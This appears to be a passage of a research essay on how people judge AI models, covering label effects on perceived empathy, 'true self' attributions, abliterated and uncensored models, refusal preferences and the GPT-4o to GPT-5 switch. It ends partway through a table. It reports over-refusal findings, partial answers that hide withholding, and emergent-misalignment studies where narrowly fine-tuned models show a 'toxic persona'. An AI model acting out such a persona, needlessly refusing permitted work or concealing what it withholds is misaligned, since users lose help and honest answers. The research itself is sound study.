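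Rubin and colleagues also found that people felt less empathy in a "human" reply if they suspected that an AI had helped to write it. As with the microdosers who guessed what was in their capsules, the suspicion may have changed how people felt about the reply, or a stilted reply may have made them suspicious.

The label mattered most for replies that emphasised shared feelings and care. Similarly, Zhao found significant label effects on how much the writer seemed to share the person's feelings and to care, but not on how well the writer seemed to understand them. This pattern makes sense if people are judging sincerity. "I feel sad with you" is a statement about the writer, and many people doubt it when they are told the writer is a chatbot, though in these studies the label was often false.

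*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) similarly found in an experiment that a human label raised ratings of empathy by 0.27 standard deviations and of reliability by 0.28, but left ratings of comprehensibility unchanged. Readers without medical training can tell whether advice is easy to follow, but not whether it is reliable. Labels did influence judgments of readability in the study by Zhu and colleagues, perhaps because the workers had to choose between two texts they found about equally readable.

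Labeling a text as AI-generated doesn't always change how people respond to it. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies. The messages shifted their views by almost 10 percentage points on average, whether the label named an AI or a human expert, and most participants believed the label. By contrast, *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports experiments with 4,976 people in which an AI label made headlines seem less accurate, even when the headlines were true and written by a person. Altay and Gilardi attribute this to readers' assumption that "AI-generated" means no human was involved. The results might differ because readers can weigh an argument themselves but have to take a headline on trust.

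People may also want a human reply even when they don't expect a better one. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants repeatedly chose between a reply from a person and one from an AI, always with truthful labels. In the first three studies, they chose the person between 57% and 62% of the time, yet they rated the AI replies higher, by 0.89 points on a seven-point scale in the first study. Student assistants wrote the human replies in that study. When the researchers used selected replies, some of them by trained crisis responders, the AI's lead shrank to about 0.2 points. Whether AI replies are rated as more comforting therefore depends heavily on who writes the human ones.

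Wenger and colleagues describe a dispute about whether this comfort is worth having. Critics call AI empathy fake, and perhaps deceptive, because the system has no feelings to share. Others reply that empathy should be judged by whether the recipient feels cared for. The two sides can agree on every rating in these experiments and still disagree about AI empathy, because critics are concerned with the writer's sincerity and the others with the reader's experience.

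### Originals and copies

People care about the origin of objects too. In 1937 a painting called *The Disciples at Emmaus* sold for £1.8 million as a work by Vermeer. Its value collapsed when it turned out to be by the forger Han van Meegeren, although the paint on the canvas had not changed.

*Art and authenticity* (Newman and Bloom, 2012) reports five experiments on why an original is worth more than a perfect duplicate. *The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork* (Jarrett, 2012) describes two of them. In one, 180 people estimated the value of two similar paintings of a covered bridge. Those who read that two artists had painted the same scene by coincidence gave the paintings similar values. Those who read that one artist had copied the other valued the copy much less and the first painting more. Newman and Bloom conclude that people value the creative act behind a work as well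 as the finished object.

In the other experiment, 256 people read about the making of a bronze sculpture or a piece of furniture. They valued the sculpture much more if the artist had shaped it by hand rather than by machine, but the method made far less difference to how they valued the furniture. Newman and Bloom call this contagion, the idea that something of the artist passes into an object through touch.

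*The Mind in the Object* offers another explanation, that people value symbolic objects as expressions of a human mind. Its experiments varied whether the symbols came from a person or from software. The origin mattered for symbolic objects but not for functional or decorative ones, and neither creative performance nor physical touch could explain the result. Either explanation would help explain the label effects on text. A sympathetic letter is a symbolic object, while a summary of a news article is closer to a functional one. But the workers who judged summaries for Zhu and colleagues also favoured those labelled as human, so the value people place on human expression can't fully explain the label effects.

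Users who prefer an unrestricted AI model tend to think of it as the original and of the standard model as an altered version. But people make abliterated models by editing a chat model that the developer has already released, so in their case the standard model is the original. If authenticity means being close to the source, an abliterated model is less authentic than the model it came from.

An abliterated model loses only its refusals and keeps most of its later training, so the edit does not return it to an earlier state. A defender could compare the edit to cleaning a painting, where the restorer works last but brings back what the artist made. Removing one disliked figure from the painting is a closer comparison.

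### Why people find what they value in the true self

Users who say that a model has been set free usually have in mind a true self rather than a sequence of versions. Psychologists have found that judgments about which parts of another person belong to the true self depend heavily on who is judging.

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that observers are more likely to see someone's true self in behaviour they consider morally good. People tend to think that a neglectful father who becomes loving has revealed his true self, but to attribute the opposite change to something more superficial. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated this study with 803 Americans and found the same tendency, but weaker. The moral direction of the change explained 20% of the variation, compared with 39% in the original study.

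What counts as good depends on the observer. *The True Self*, by Strohminger, Knobe and Newman, discusses the case of a Christian who is attracted to people of the same sex but is convinced that homosexuality is a sin. Liberals tend to see the attraction as part of the person's true self, and conservatives do not. People assign either feelings or beliefs to the true self, depending on which they think are good, rather than following a general rule that impulses are real and self-control is a mask.

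These findings may explain why users disagree about AI models. A person who values frankness may think a blunt answer comes from the real model and a refusal comes from the company's lawyers. Someone who values caution may see the refusal as part of the model's character and the blunt persona as a corruption of it. Both would believe they had discovered something about the model, although their judgments would partly reflect their own values.

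The research concerns judgments about people, so it may not carry over to AI. The shoggoth drawing is some evidence that it doesn't, because it shows a monster behind the mask. Strohminger and colleagues report that even misanthropes think other people are good deep down, and that the only known way to remove this tendency was to tell participants outright that someone's true self was bad. Perhaps people are less generous to machines, or perhaps decades of stories about evil computers have shaped what they expect. Researchers could test whether the findings carry over by describing a model that gives frank answers under some conditions and cautious ones under others, then asking people which answers show what it is really like. If the 2014 findings apply to AI, people should tend to choose the answers that show whichever trait they value more.

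### Does preference training put a mask on a model?

Some evidence supports the belief that training hides something. An abliterated model can answer questions it used to decline, without further training on the subject, so it must already have had the ability to answer them.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found something similar for whole characters. They trained copies of GPT-4o on bad advice about a single subject, and the copies then behaved badly on other subjects too. One copy, trained only on incorrect car maintenance advice, suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

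To find out why, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features, many of which people can interpret. They built it using some of the text from GPT-4o's original training and obtained 2.1 million features. They took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad advice, strengthened each one in the ordinary GPT-4o, and kept the ten that most influenced harmful behaviour. The most influential represented what they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the ordinary model give malicious answers without further training, and weakening it made the badly trained copies behave better.

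So an ordinary chat model contains the means to produce characters that its users seldom meet. Wang and colleagues suggest that the narrow training may draw on a representation the model already had. This is the best argument for the mask belief, and it refutes the view that safety training simply deletes unwanted behaviour.

It doesn't follow that any of these characters is the real one. A crime writer can create a convincing murderer without being one. But a writer also has a character of their own that we can ask about separately, and whether a model has anything comparable is disputed. The toxic persona is also easy to remove. In one case, training on about 200 examples of good behaviour completely eliminated the malicious answers. If being easy to bring out made a character authentic, the polite assistant would be as authentic as the toxic persona.

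Some of the models Wang and colleagues studied write out their reasoning before they answer, and the role they were playing sometimes appeared there by name. The ordinary version of OpenAI's o3-mini often referred to answering as ChatGPT. Versions rewarded for incorrect answers sometimes referred to "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy" persona instead. These names resemble characters that people have invented online for chatbots, so they seem more like borrowed roles than signs of a hidden self.

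Training also produces unrestricted behaviour. For comparison, Wang and colleagues used a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which had no safety training. OpenAI filtered refusals out of the examples used for later training, and then used a reward model to train it to answer every request. The model therefore learned to answer everything through training, as it would have learned to refuse, and was not simply a base model left alone. When a user creates an unrestricted persona with instructions, that persona is a role the user wrote.

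The helpful-only model was not a shoggoth either. It showed no general malice until the researchers trained it on bad advice. Before that, it gave harmful answers on 7% of their test, in a few narrow areas. Some of these answers were serious, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user.

A more careful defender of the mask belief could give up the idea that one persona is real and look for what all the personas share. Researchers could ask a model the same questions under many personas, and before and after different kinds of training, to see whether any preferences persist. A preference that persisted throughout would be a better candidate for the model's own than anything it said in a single persona. But that preference might be trivial, such as a liking for tidy paragraphs, and it might come from the training that users want to strip away.

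A developer can train a model to deny that it has feelings whether or not the denial is true, so the user on OpenAI's forum had good reason not to take the standard denials as proof. The confession that followed isn't proof either, because a persona that users or developers have shaped to sound candid will sound candid whether or not it has anything to confess. To find out whether a model is concealing something, researchers need evidence other than its descriptions of itself. Features like those Wang and colleagues measured are a start, though so far they show only which character a model is producing, not whether its statements are sincere.

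## What changes when a model refuses less

An unrestricted model answers requests that a standard model declines, though this may not reveal a true self. Users can notice the difference even if nobody tells them the model is unrestricted. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) measured it by giving selected models unsafe prompts about election disinformation, crime and ways around regulations. Unmodified models complied with 18.8% of the requests, while versions that people had modified to refuse less complied with 74.1% on average. Larger models are usually more capable, but modified models with 14 billion parameters sometimes complied as often as models with 70 billion, so a model's willingness to answer is a poor guide to the quality of its answers.

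How far the extra answers explain users' enthusiasm depends on how much people dislike refusals and how often they get them.

### How much people dislike refusals

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 blind comparisons from Chatbot Arena. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and trained a small language model on them to classify all the replies by type. In an ethical refusal, a chatbot declines a request as unsafe, illegal or inappropriate. In a technical refusal, it declines because it lacks the ability or information to answer, as when someone asks for the current gold price. A disclaimer is a warning attached to a real attempt to answer.

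| Type of reply | Share of replies | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Answer with technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Ethical refusals won only 4% of the time against a normal answer, and technical refusals won 13%. Both models had received the same prompt and voters hadn't seen the models' names, so neither the prompt alone nor the names can explain these losses. The automatic sorting made some mistakes (it was right for 88% of the replies that Pasch set aside to test it), but random errors would tend to make the gap between refusals and answers look smaller.

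Pasch suggests that people dislike ethical refusals more than technical ones because an ethical refusal implies a judgment of the person asking. Another possibility is that many of these refusals were unnecessary. OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags harmful content, did not flag 70% of the prompts that led to ethical refusals. Some of those prompts asked for light-hearted jokes or help with cheating in video games. Ethical refusals won 11% of the time on flagged prompts and 7% on the others, so voters were slightly more forgiving when there was a clear reason to refuse. Ethical refusals one standard deviation longer won about nine percentage points more often, perhaps because they gave reasons or suggested an alternative.

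Votes show which reply people prefer, but not whether a refusal drives them away. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied this using logs of real conversations with 15 models. A model sometimes refuses one user's request but answers the same request from another. For example, two conversations with Vicuna-13b began with an identical request for a gangster's speech. In one, Vicuna refused and the user left. In the other, it complied and the user sent another message. Kireyev compared many such near-identical prompts and adjusted statistically for the content and riskiness of the remaining prompts.

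Thirteen combinations of a model and a set of conversations had enough data for precise estimates. In seven, a refusal made the user 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect. Simple comparisons can exaggerate this effect, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the model replies. For the model Koala-13b, the gap between refused and answered requests was 21 points before Kireyev's adjustments and 3 points after.

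The effect also depended on who was using the model. Refusals by GPT-4o led to a drop of 7.6 points in general traffic but only 2.9 in a sample with more risky prompts. In a similar sample for GPT-3.5, many users continued the conversation after a refusal. Excluding empty messages, 78% of their follow-ups repeated or escalated the request, so continuing a conversation doesn't prove that a user is satisfied. The logs come from research platforms that attract enthusiasts, and most of the models are several years old. Kireyev warns against applying the figures to consumer products.

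### Softer refusals and invented answers

A standard model can decline a request in ways that annoy people more or less. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people to imagine putting eight questions to chatbots. Each question came with a harmless or harmful motive. For example, participants might request classic jokes for a light-hearted book, or in order to rework them and offend people. They then saw a reply that GPT-4o had written in advance, in one of five styles:

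- a flat refusal
- a refusal with an explanation
- a refusal that pointed to a safer topic
- partial compliance, which gave general information without specific guidance and didn't mention that anything was missing
- full compliance

Participants liked full compliance best, even when playing someone with a harmful motive. Partial compliance came next. Compared with full compliance, it lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

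Part of an unrestricted model's advantage might disappear if standard models gave partial answers more often. Zheng and colleagues found that the nine models they tested seldom gave them, and that reward models often scored them lowest of all. But a partial answer conceals that the model is withholding something, so users who complain that standard models lack candour might like such answers less once they noticed.

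The best predictor of every rating was how well participants thought the reply matched their expectations, while the motive made almost no difference. This looks like an expectancy effect, but participants judged the match only afterwards, as in the experiment by Morabito and colleagues, so their opinion of the reply may have shaped that judgment. Their views of what was ethically appropriate also depended on the style of reply they had just seen, so they may not have had firm expectations to begin with.

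Some people even prefer a false answer to no answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people AI replies to 18 general-knowledge questions. In each of the five groups, half of the answers were true and half were invented. Four of the groups also saw two or four refusals, which began "I'm unable to answer that question" or something very similar.

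On a five-point scale, participants were 0.75 points more satisfied with true answers than with invented ones. Their average satisfaction with true and invented answers combined was 1.94 points higher than with refusals. Invented answers therefore satisfied participants about a point and a half more than refusals did, even though participants rated the invented answers 0.82 points less accurate than the true ones.

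An explanation made refusals more acceptable only when they were rare. It raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91 in the groups that saw two refusals, but the increase from 1.24 to 1.41 in the groups that saw four was not significant.

These results weaken one argument for the honesty of unrestricted models. A person who always gets an answer may be more satisfied even if some answers are guesses. Whether unrestricted models guess more often than standard ones is a separate question.

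At the end, participants also rated the whole system on qualities such as intelligence, trustworthiness and usefulness. These ratings did not differ significantly among the five groups, though one system never refused and others refused four of the 18 questions. Only participants with a strong need for definite answers gave higher ratings to the system that never refused, by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. People can evidently dislike a refusal without thinking less of the model. But the researchers chose the questions, and a refusal probably matters more to someone who needs the answer.

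The refusals in this experiment were about inability, not policy. Users may more easily forgive a model that doesn't know the answer than one that knows and won't tell them. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and classified their refusals. The models cited ethical reasons in 70% of refusals, gave no reason in 23%, and cited company policy in 6% and inability in only 1%. Since Pasch's voters disliked ethical refusals more than technical ones, a standard model's refusals may lower its overall rating more than the ones Nahar and colleagues tested.

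### Whether removing refusals makes a model more capable

Answering more requests can't explain why users such as zekses also report an improvement on ordinary ones. Safety training may make a model less capable, and removing its refusals may restore some of the lost ability. Removing refusals could instead damage the model, in which case these users would be mistaken.

In 2025, the AI search company Perplexity modified DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that the original answered sensitive political questions with approved Communist Party messages. Perplexity identified about 300 censored subjects, retrained the model to discuss them, and named the result R1 1776.

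On those subjects, a user has good reason to call the new model more forthcoming. *R1 1776*, Perplexity's page about the model, describes a test of more than 1,000 questions in several languages, in which human raters and AI judges looked for evasive or sanitised replies. The test measures openness rather than accuracy, and a model can answer a political question directly and still get the facts wrong.

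The same page describes the model's maths and reasoning scores as "on par" with the original's. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* lists the tests as MMLU, DROP, MATH-500 and AIME 2024. Perplexity's *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B* gives figures for a smaller model before and after the same kind of retraining:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship of Chinese topics | 80.53 | 0.2 |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 70 | 70 |
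| MATH-500 (maths problems) | 94.5 | 94.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.52 | 88.40 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 84.55 | 84.83 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 65.2 | 65.05 |

The censorship almost vanished, but the other scores changed by no more than 0.3 points, some up and some down. On MATH-500, which has 500 problems, 0.3 points is one or two problems. The match on AIME 2024 is weaker evidence because that test has only 30 problems. The scores provide no evidence that the retraining made the model better or worse at these tasks.

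A user's test of the full-sized R1 1776 first suggested otherwise. sszymczyk, in *This model performs worse in complex problems compared to the DeepSeek R1*, had both models solve puzzles about family relationships:

| People in the puzzle | DeepSeek-R1 | R1 1776 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.965 | 0.980 |
| 16 | 0.980 | 0.975 |
| 32 | 0.945 | 0.675 |
| 64 | 0.780 | 0.205 |

A fault in Perplexity's service appears to have caused these scores, which could have been mistaken for evidence that the retraining had damaged the model's ability to reason at length. A Perplexity employee at first doubted that sszymczyk had run the test correctly. But sszymczyk had also noticed that the model's written reasoning got worse as it went on, with missing spaces, stray capitals and misspelt words. The employee then found the fault. A separately run copy of the model scored 0.775 on the hardest puzzles, almost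 the same as the original. After Perplexity repaired the service, sszymczyk found almost no difference between the models, even on puzzles with 128 people.

The poor results were real, but the retraining hadn't caused them. An unrestricted model can likewise look better because of something other than the model. Users often run it on a different service or with different settings and hidden instructions, any of which could improve its replies. Even in a blind comparison, researchers would attribute that improvement to the model unless they kept those conditions the same.

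R1 1776 is also a limited test of the larger claim. Perplexity's retraining dealt with political censorship, not with everything that a standard model refuses. And equal scores before and after retraining can't show whether the earlier training reduced the model's abilities, because removing refusals may not restore what was lost. To measure any loss, a developer could train two copies of one base model in the same way, except for leaving the safety examples out of one, and compare their scores on tasks that neither refuses.

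Sokhansanj cites earlier research in which models lost most of their safeguards without performing substantially worse on general tasks, but accepts that some modified models get worse. Neither those results nor Perplexity's are evidence that models become more capable in general when they refuse less. They also don't show whether an unrestricted model writes better fiction or sounds more natural.

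### How the mix of prompts changes the verdict

Two people can compare the same models fairly and reach different verdicts because they ask for different things. Suppose the unrestricted model wins 90% of comparisons when the standard model refuses and 50% when it doesn't. If the standard model refuses a share r of the prompts, the unrestricted model's overall win rate is:

win rate = 0.9r + 0.5(1 − r) = 0.5 + 0.4r

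The standard and unrestricted models are equally good whenever both answer. The unrestricted model wins 52% overall if the standard model refuses 5% of prompts, and 66% if it refuses 40%, even though the models are the same in both cases.

The unrestricted model can even win overall if it is worse at everything else. Suppose it still wins 90% of comparisons when the standard model refuses, but only 45% of the rest. Its overall win rate is then 0.45 + 0.45r, which passes 50% once the standard model refuses more than one prompt in nine:

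| Prompts the standard model refuses | Overall win rate if equal elsewhere | Overall win rate if worse elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7% | 51.1% | 46.2% |
| 5% | 52.0% | 47.3% |
| 20% | 58.0% | 54.0% |
| 40% | 66.0% | 63.0% |

The first row uses the share of ethical refusals in Pasch's data. Winning 51.1% of votes is so close to an even split that it would take more than 8,000 votes to distinguish it clearly from chance. Refusals alone would hardly make the unrestricted model look better to a general user whose prompts resemble those in Pasch's data. But they might matter more than anything else to someone who tests computer security or writes violent fiction.

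Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, found a similar pattern in votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Proprietary models gave better replies than open-source models but refused more often, so open-source models could compete with them on risky prompts. Kireyev and Vitorino estimate that a uniform refusal policy could strengthen the proprietary models' position, because open-source models would no longer have the advantage of refusing less often.

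People who look for an unrestricted model probably send more risky prompts than other users do. Many may also start with questions that their old model refused, which would make their first impression especially favourable. A fair test should therefore report results separately for prompts that the standard model refuses and prompts that it answers.

### How the word "unrestricted" might change ratings

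A label could make users prefer an unrestricted model even on prompts that a restricted model also answers. In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory of reactance, which holds that people who feel a freedom is being taken away want it back and find the forbidden option more attractive. In 1973 Stephen Worchel and Susan Arnold applied the theory to censorship. They found that people who learned a censor had blocked a speech wanted to hear it more and moved closer to its position without having heard it.

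The label "unrestricted" implies that a model will provide something other models withhold. A user might value the lack of restrictions without ever sending a request that other models would refuse. They might also find an ordinary reply more candid because they think the model was free to say anything. A standard model's reply to the same question could seem guarded, even if it left nothing out.

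Moralising refusals might strengthen this reaction. *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’* (Zappavigna, 2025) found that chatbot refusals tend to raise the stakes with the user despite a contrite opening. Newer models often omit that opening. Li and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, compared with at most 4% for models from early 2026. But 39% of refusals across all 16 models included some useful alternative help, which might soften the reaction. Li and colleagues studied only the models' replies, not how users felt about them.

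Reactance better explains why people would want to try an unrestricted model than why they would rate it highly afterwards. People in the censorship experiment judged a speech they hadn't heard, whereas users rate replies they have read. High expectations could raise those ratings through assimilation or lower them through contrast.

The label could also lower ratings from the start. "Uncensored" may suggest pornography, bad advice or an amateur's modification, and a person who expects mistakes will look harder for them. Political loyalties can also affect ratings. The name R1 1776 alludes to the American Declaration of Independence, which will please some users and irritate others. sszymczyk complained that pro-China commenters on Reddit attacked Perplexity when R1 1776 did badly on the family puzzles, then played down the same test when the model did well.

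The studies of refusals can't show which of these reactions is most common, because they didn't vary the label. Pasch's voters and the participants in Nahar and colleagues' experiment saw no model names. Zheng and colleagues varied the replies and the motives, and Kireyev compared conversations with the same model. The label experiments in earlier sections kept the outputs the same, but their labels described a model's ability or a text's author, not how restricted the model was.

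A direct experiment would show everyone the same stored replies. Researchers would tell one group that the replies came from an unrestricted model, tell a second group that they came from a standard model, and tell a third group nothing. They would use only questions that standard models answer, so that the replies fit either label. Comparing the groups would show whether the "unrestricted" label raises ratings, the "standard" label lowers them, or both.

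To test for reactance specifically, the researchers could first have another chatbot refuse a reasonable request from half the people in each group. If reactance is the cause, the "unrestricted" label should raise ratings most among people who were just refused. If it raises everyone's ratings equally, the more likely explanation is a general belief that uncensored models are better.

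## Blind tests and complaints after model changes

When a company replaces one AI model with another, many users say the new model is worse. They know about the switch, so their complaints reflect both how the new model performs and what they believe about it. Blind comparisons of the two models can help separate these effects.

The best-documented case is OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5. Neither model was unrestricted, but users praised GPT-4o in similar terms, as warmer, more human and less held back. A commenter quoted in thezvi's *GPT-5s Are Alive* called GPT-5 "extremely repressed".

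### How GPT-4o left and came back

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and began removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT, where it had been the default model for most users. Willison (2025) notes in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no transition period and that old conversations opened in GPT-5. Users protested that the new model was cold, curt and less creative. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to restore GPT-4o for subscribers, and by August 12 all paying users could select it again. Altman called the sudden removal of models that people relied on "a mistake", according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*.

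The protests were about more than the quality of the replies. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts with the hashtag #Keep4o from 381 accounts on X. About 27% expressed a personal attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described depending on it for work. Many users also objected that OpenAI had taken away their choice of model. A later analysis, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), sorted about 57,000 posts by theme. Only 15% were mainly about experiences with GPT-4o, while 11% were about the campaign itself and 10% were about users' rights and the governance of AI.

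Reactance could make users dislike a replacement model before reading any of its output, and make the model they lost seem better than it did when it was freely available.

GPT-4o's return was temporary. In January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on February 13 because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Campaigners disputed that this figure measured demand. They pointed out that ChatGPT kept switching people to GPT-5 and that free users couldn't select GPT-4o at all, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were by then building their own versions of the model.

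Business customers could use GPT-4o in their customised chatbots until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Software developers kept access for longer, but OpenAI plans to shut down their last text versions on January 14, 2027. The campaign was still active in October 2026, when its main petition had 23,930 signatures. According to 量子位, the campaign's demands shrank from restoring GPT-4o to publishing the model's parameters, and finally to promising not to delete them.

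A similar protest followed in November 2026, when OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reported that the model's fans considered its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior. Familiarity may explain part of this pattern, because people have built habits around the model they are about to lose. Each new model could also be worse at something its predecessor's fans valued. We can't tell from the protests which explanation is right, because everyone knew which model they were using.

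### Comparing the models without their names

About a week after GPT-5's release, an anonymous developer set up a website where anyone could compare the two models blind. According to VentureBeat, visitors saw pairs of replies to the same prompts and picked a favourite in each of 5, 10 or 20 rounds. The site then told them which model they had chosen more often. The developer had instructed both models to write short replies without formatting, "because else its too easy to see which one is which".

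A slight majority of the people who posted their results on social media had preferred GPT-5. They had chosen to take the test and to share the outcome, and someone with a surprising result may be more likely to share it. A single visitor's result is also weak evidence. thezvi picked GPT-5 11 times and GPT-4o 9 times, found many of the replies essentially the same, and usually hated both. Someone choosing at random over 20 rounds would favor one of the models by at least 11 to 9 82% of the time. A visitor would have to choose the same model at least 15 times out of 20 before chance became an unlikely explanation. In the five-round version, random choices would produce even a 5 to 0 score about 6% of the time.

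Surge AI ran a more controlled test of GPT-4o and GPT-5, with 490 paid evaluators and 850 conversations. The company paid for the study itself, but it sells human evaluations and training data to AI developers, so it benefits if human judgments reveal something that automated tests miss. The evaluators wrote their own prompts about personal matters, for example to vent or ask for sensitive life advice. The researchers randomly assigned the names "Model A" and "Model B" to the two models each time. The evaluators preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, and called the rest a tie.

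Surge AI describes this as "a clear preference" for GPT-4o, but reports no significance test. If the two models were equally popular, chance would produce a gap of five points or more about 13% of the time in a sample of this size. With the margin of error included, the result ranges from roughly one point in favour of GPT-5 to 11 points in favour of GPT-4o. Many evaluators judged more than one conversation, which probably makes the true uncertainty somewhat larger.

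The evaluators' more specific judgments are stronger evidence of a difference. They marked GPT-4o down for flattery in 9% of conversations and GPT-5 in 2%, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. They said more than half of each model's replies sounded robotic, but GPT-4o did clearly better. Some found GPT-5 too detached, while others preferred its practical suggestions. One evaluator wrote that talking to GPT-4o felt like talking to a friend, and another complained that it offered only validation.

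Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) included GPT-4o in *When AI Gives Advice* partly because of the #Keep4o protests. They recruited 161 people with relevant jobs, such as teachers, therapists and personal trainers. Each participant read two Reddit posts asking for help with self-discipline and judged four anonymous replies to each post, one from GPT-4o, one from another model and two from Reddit users.

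The raters gave GPT-4o slightly higher average scores than GPT-5 on nearly every quality, including warmth and likely effectiveness, though they found GPT-5 slightly less eager to please. When they ranked the replies from best to worst, the two models placed about equally. GPT-4o did better when the raters considered long-term benefit, but the difference was not significant. The paper's abstract says GPT-4o beat GPT-5 "on all metrics except sycophancy", which is a stronger claim than the rankings support.

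Evaluators who didn't know which model they were using still found GPT-4o warmer and more flattering than GPT-5, so at least part of the impression that GPT-5 was cold came from the model itself, not from users expecting to dislike it. The evidence that people preferred GPT-4o overall is weaker, and people were divided about which model they liked.

The blinding was also imperfect, because an evaluator who had followed the news could have recognised GPT-4o by its well-known emojis and enthusiasm. Surge AI doesn't report whether it asked evaluators to guess which model was which, so some preferences may still reflect what evaluators had heard about GPT-5.

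### Why the results differ

The tests handled style differently. The voting site removed formatting and kept replies short, which made the models harder to recognise but also removed some of what GPT-4o's fans liked about it. Surge AI kept the models' style, so its evaluators judged something closer to what ChatGPT users saw but could more easily recognise the models.

The length of the exchange also matters. Visitors to the voting site judged single replies to prompts they hadn't written. Surge AI's evaluators wrote prompts about their own concerns, and many commented on whether a reply invited them to continue. They liked GPT-5's follow-up questions but found its offers of help formulaic. That advantage would disappear in a test that allowed only a few plain sentences. Neither test resembled months of daily use, and most people who protested had used GPT-4o for much longer than an evaluator's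 session.

The name "GPT-5" also covers several models. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* ranks models by the votes of people who compare two replies in the middle of ordinary conversations. Its list included GPT-5 Chat, the version used in ChatGPT for quick replies, and a separate GPT-5 that reasons before it answers. The researchers temporarily added the reasoning model at two more levels of effort. The ranks below are out of 22 models, and "style control" is a statistical adjustment for features such as length and formatting:

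| Version | Rank with style control | Rank without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 1 (tied) | 3 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 14 | 18 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 19 | 18 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 21 | 20 |

The reasoning model also did poorly outside casual chat. Scale AI separately asked people to write prompts designed to compare models, and GPT-5 lost most of its votes against 11 of 12 opponents. Like Surge AI, Scale AI sells human expertise to AI developers. It doesn't state in its post whether voters could see the models' names. The rankings don't include GPT-4o, so they can't show which of the two models people prefer.

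It can be misleading to treat every complaint about GPT-5 as a judgment of one model. At launch, ChatGPT used a router, a program that chose which version of GPT-5 answered each prompt. thezvi reports that the router was broken at first, and quotes the researcher Ethan Mollick, who said a user might get one of the best available models or one of the worst, even within a single conversation. The blind tests by Surge AI and the anonymous developer used GPT-5 Chat directly. Some early users may therefore have been right about the replies they got, even if GPT-5 Chat would have done well in a blind test.

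Preferences also varied from person to person. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models* (2026), seven people compared 20 pairs of texts by GPT-5 and GPT-4o. As a group they leaned towards GPT-5 when it used high reasoning effort, but one person preferred GPT-4o overall, as well as for authenticity and emotional effect. With only seven judges, replacing one or two could noticeably change the result.

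None of these tests specifically recruited people who were attached to GPT-4o, who may have had reasons beyond nostalgia to prefer it. Lai describes users who had spent a long time learning GPT-4o's quirks and developing prompts that suited it. GPT-5 may really have given these users worse replies because they were still using those prompts. Blind-test participants without such prompts could find almost no difference between the models even if the difference is large for experienced users. To find out, researchers would need to have experienced users compare both models blind with their own prompts.

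As with New Coke, a minority can feel strongly even when the overall vote is nearly even. The size of the protest is therefore not evidence that blind tests are wrong or that the protesters imagined the difference.

People sometimes prefer an older model even when nobody is protesting a change. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), people tended to prefer conversational replies by GPT-3.5 to those by its successor, GPT-4o. The researchers examined 60 replies more closely and found GPT-4o wordier and less engaging, despite its reputation for warmth. A model that does better on standard tests can evidently be less pleasant to talk to.

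### Whether the new models lost their empathy

Some researchers have concluded that GPT-4o's fans were mistaken. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, gave GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini the same scripted messages in 14 emotional conversations, each repeated five times. The conversations included a grieving user, a lonely retiree and a teenager who disclosed self-harm. An AI judge scored all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10:

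| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
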